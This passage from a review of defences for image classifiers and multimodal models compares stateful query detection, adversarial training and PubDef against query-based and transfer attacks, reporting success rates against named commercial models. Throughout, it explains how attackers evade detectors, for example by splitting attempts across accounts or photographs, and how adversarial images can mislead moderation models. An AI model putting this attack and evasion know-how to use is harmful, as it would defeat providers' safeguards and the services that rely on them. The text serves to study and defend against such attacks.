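If the success rates include images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, the training was even more effective than the table suggests. The single-step attack's 14.4% would then be no higher than the error rate on clean images, meaning the attack added no errors. But the training nearly doubled the errors on clean images. It also used changes of the same size as the attacks did, so the results don't show how accurate the classifier would be against larger ones.

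The trained model still needed a detector. The Boundary Attack succeeded against the model 95% of the time, with an average of 391 detections, and the best version of NES succeeded 17% of the time, with 442 detections. The hybrid attack's success rate fell from 14% to 5%, while its detections per success stayed at 82. If failed attempts use up as many accounts as successful ones, an attacker would need about 1,640 accounts for each adversarial example, up from nearly 600.

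Li and colleagues later paired Blacklight with the same kind of training. Papernot and colleagues' copying attack never succeeded against the combination, and Blacklight detected query-based attacks as well as before. The copying attack's failure is weaker evidence about transfer, because the attack dates from 2016 and works best against small models.

### Transfer to current models

Recent tests on commercial models usually measure whether a targeted attack can make the model describe an altered picture as a different one. For example, researchers might alter a photograph of a dog so that the model describes a bus.

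The results are worse for providers than those of 2019. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best earlier method. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. A provider that tested its model only with earlier attacks could greatly underestimate the risk.

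Newer models aren't consistently more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. But *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 series was more robust than GPT-4.1 in a test that asked models whether a picture matched a caption. In the same test, picture-caption pairs prepared on ALBEF, an older open model, misled three open multimodal models 69%, 71% and 94% of the time.

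In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four earlier attack methods had a success rate of 0.0% against six commercial models. The test counted a success only if the similarity to the intended description was at least 0.9, but this strict threshold explains only part of the failure. The average similarity was never above 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at most 12% of the attempts could have succeeded even with a threshold of 0.5.

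Transfer rates also depend on how much an attack may change the image, so rates measured at different limits aren't comparable. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), tests of transfer between image classifiers commonly allow a change of 16 brightness levels per pixel value, twice the limit in much of the other research on adversarial examples.

These attacks make a model misdescribe a picture rather than break its developer's rules, so their high transfer rates can be consistent with the failed image jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues discuss. An attacker may need only a false description against a service that uses a model to moderate pictures.

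### Training against public surrogates

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, developed a defence for the case where attackers download their surrogates. They assume that the attacker can't train a model and that some other defence stops query-based attacks. The provider prepares its own model in four steps:

1. It sorts the public models for the task into groups according to how their developers trained them, for example normally, on adversarial examples or on corrupted images.
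2. It picks one model from each group, three or four in total.
3. It computes adversarial versions of its training images on these models.
4. It trains its own model on both the clean and the altered images.

The altered images don't depend on the model in training, so the provider only has to compute them once. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training this way takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training, which computes new examples on the model throughout.

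The evaluation of the defence paired each of 11 attack methods with each of 24 public surrogate models, for 264 combinations. The table shows accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy under the most damaging combination.

| Images | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
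| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef was better on both measures in every case, but it was designed specifically for this threat. Ordinary adversarial training also has to withstand white-box attacks, and PubDef's accuracy under a white-box attack was 0%.

The defence also worked against surrogates it had not trained on. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% under the three attacks used in training and 63.0% under the most damaging of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. Attacks prepared on several surrogates at once did no better than the best attack from a single surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred examples are less varied than one would expect from their number. If so, defenders could train against a few well-chosen surrogates instead of many.

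The choice of groups still matters. Leaving out the group of models trained on corrupted images reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while adding more models to each group raised it by about one point.

PubDef offers little protection against query-based attacks. After 1,000 queries of the Square Attack per image, its CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Adding random noise to every query raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8% but reduced its accuracy on clean images to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test PubDef with a stateful detector, so its combination with Blacklight remains untested.

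### What detection and training cover together

Li et al. and Chen et al. both argue that the two defences complement each other. The evidence supports this for query-based attacks and public surrogates, but it has some gaps.

| Attack | Stateful detection | Training against public surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Long query-based attack | Detects most, if the attacker doesn't adapt | Little protection |
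| Very short query-based attack | May miss it | Untested |
| Transfer from a public model | Sees nothing unusual | Stops many attacks |
| Transfer from a copy of the target | May notice the copying | Untested |
| White-box attack with stolen weights | Sees nothing unusual | No protection |

The training also has a drawback that affects every customer. The service in the earlier example receives 300 million benign images and 3,000 attack queries a day. If all 3,000 were transferred images and the laboratory results held for this service, the daily effects would be as follows.

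| Defence | Extra errors on benign images | Successful attacks prevented | Extra errors per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training, CIFAR-10, 2019 | 20.4 million | 1,782 | about 11,400 |
| PubDef, ImageNet | 5.4 million | 1,890 | about 2,900 |
| PubDef, CIFAR-10 | 600,000 | 2,658 | about 230 |

The first row uses the single-step attack. In the last row, the difference in clean accuracy is only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A service that screens for malware might accept 2,900 extra mistakes to prevent one attack, because one successful attack can do far more damage than an ordinary error, but a service that sorts holiday photographs would hardly do so.

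Adversarial training also protects a model less well if the attacker's surrogate was adversarially trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested adversarially trained models against examples prepared on other such models. Average accuracy fell to 13.16%, although the tested models largely withstood examples from ordinary surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also found that defended surrogates work better on average against defended targets.

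The two papers disagree about undefended targets. *Defense That Attacks* found robust surrogates more effective against all targets, whereas the other paper found undefended surrogates more effective against undefended targets. If the second result holds more generally, a provider that announces a robust model also tells attackers which kind of surrogate to use.

PubDef partly addresses this problem, since half of its 24 test surrogates were robust models. But its assumption that attackers can't train a surrogate is hard to defend where good training data is public. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private one, perhaps with labels from the target, and might bypass the defence. They tested only image classifiers with fixed lists of classes. A general multimodal model can describe a picture in many different ways, so its provider would have to prepare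 for many more kinds of mistake.

An attacker has reasonable odds of success even with a public surrogate. On ImageNet, the worst attack reduced PubDef's accuracy from 78.6% to 63.0%, so about one in five correctly classified photographs became errors. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five different photographs would have about a 67% chance of at least one success. The provider would receive five unrelated pictures, each sent once.
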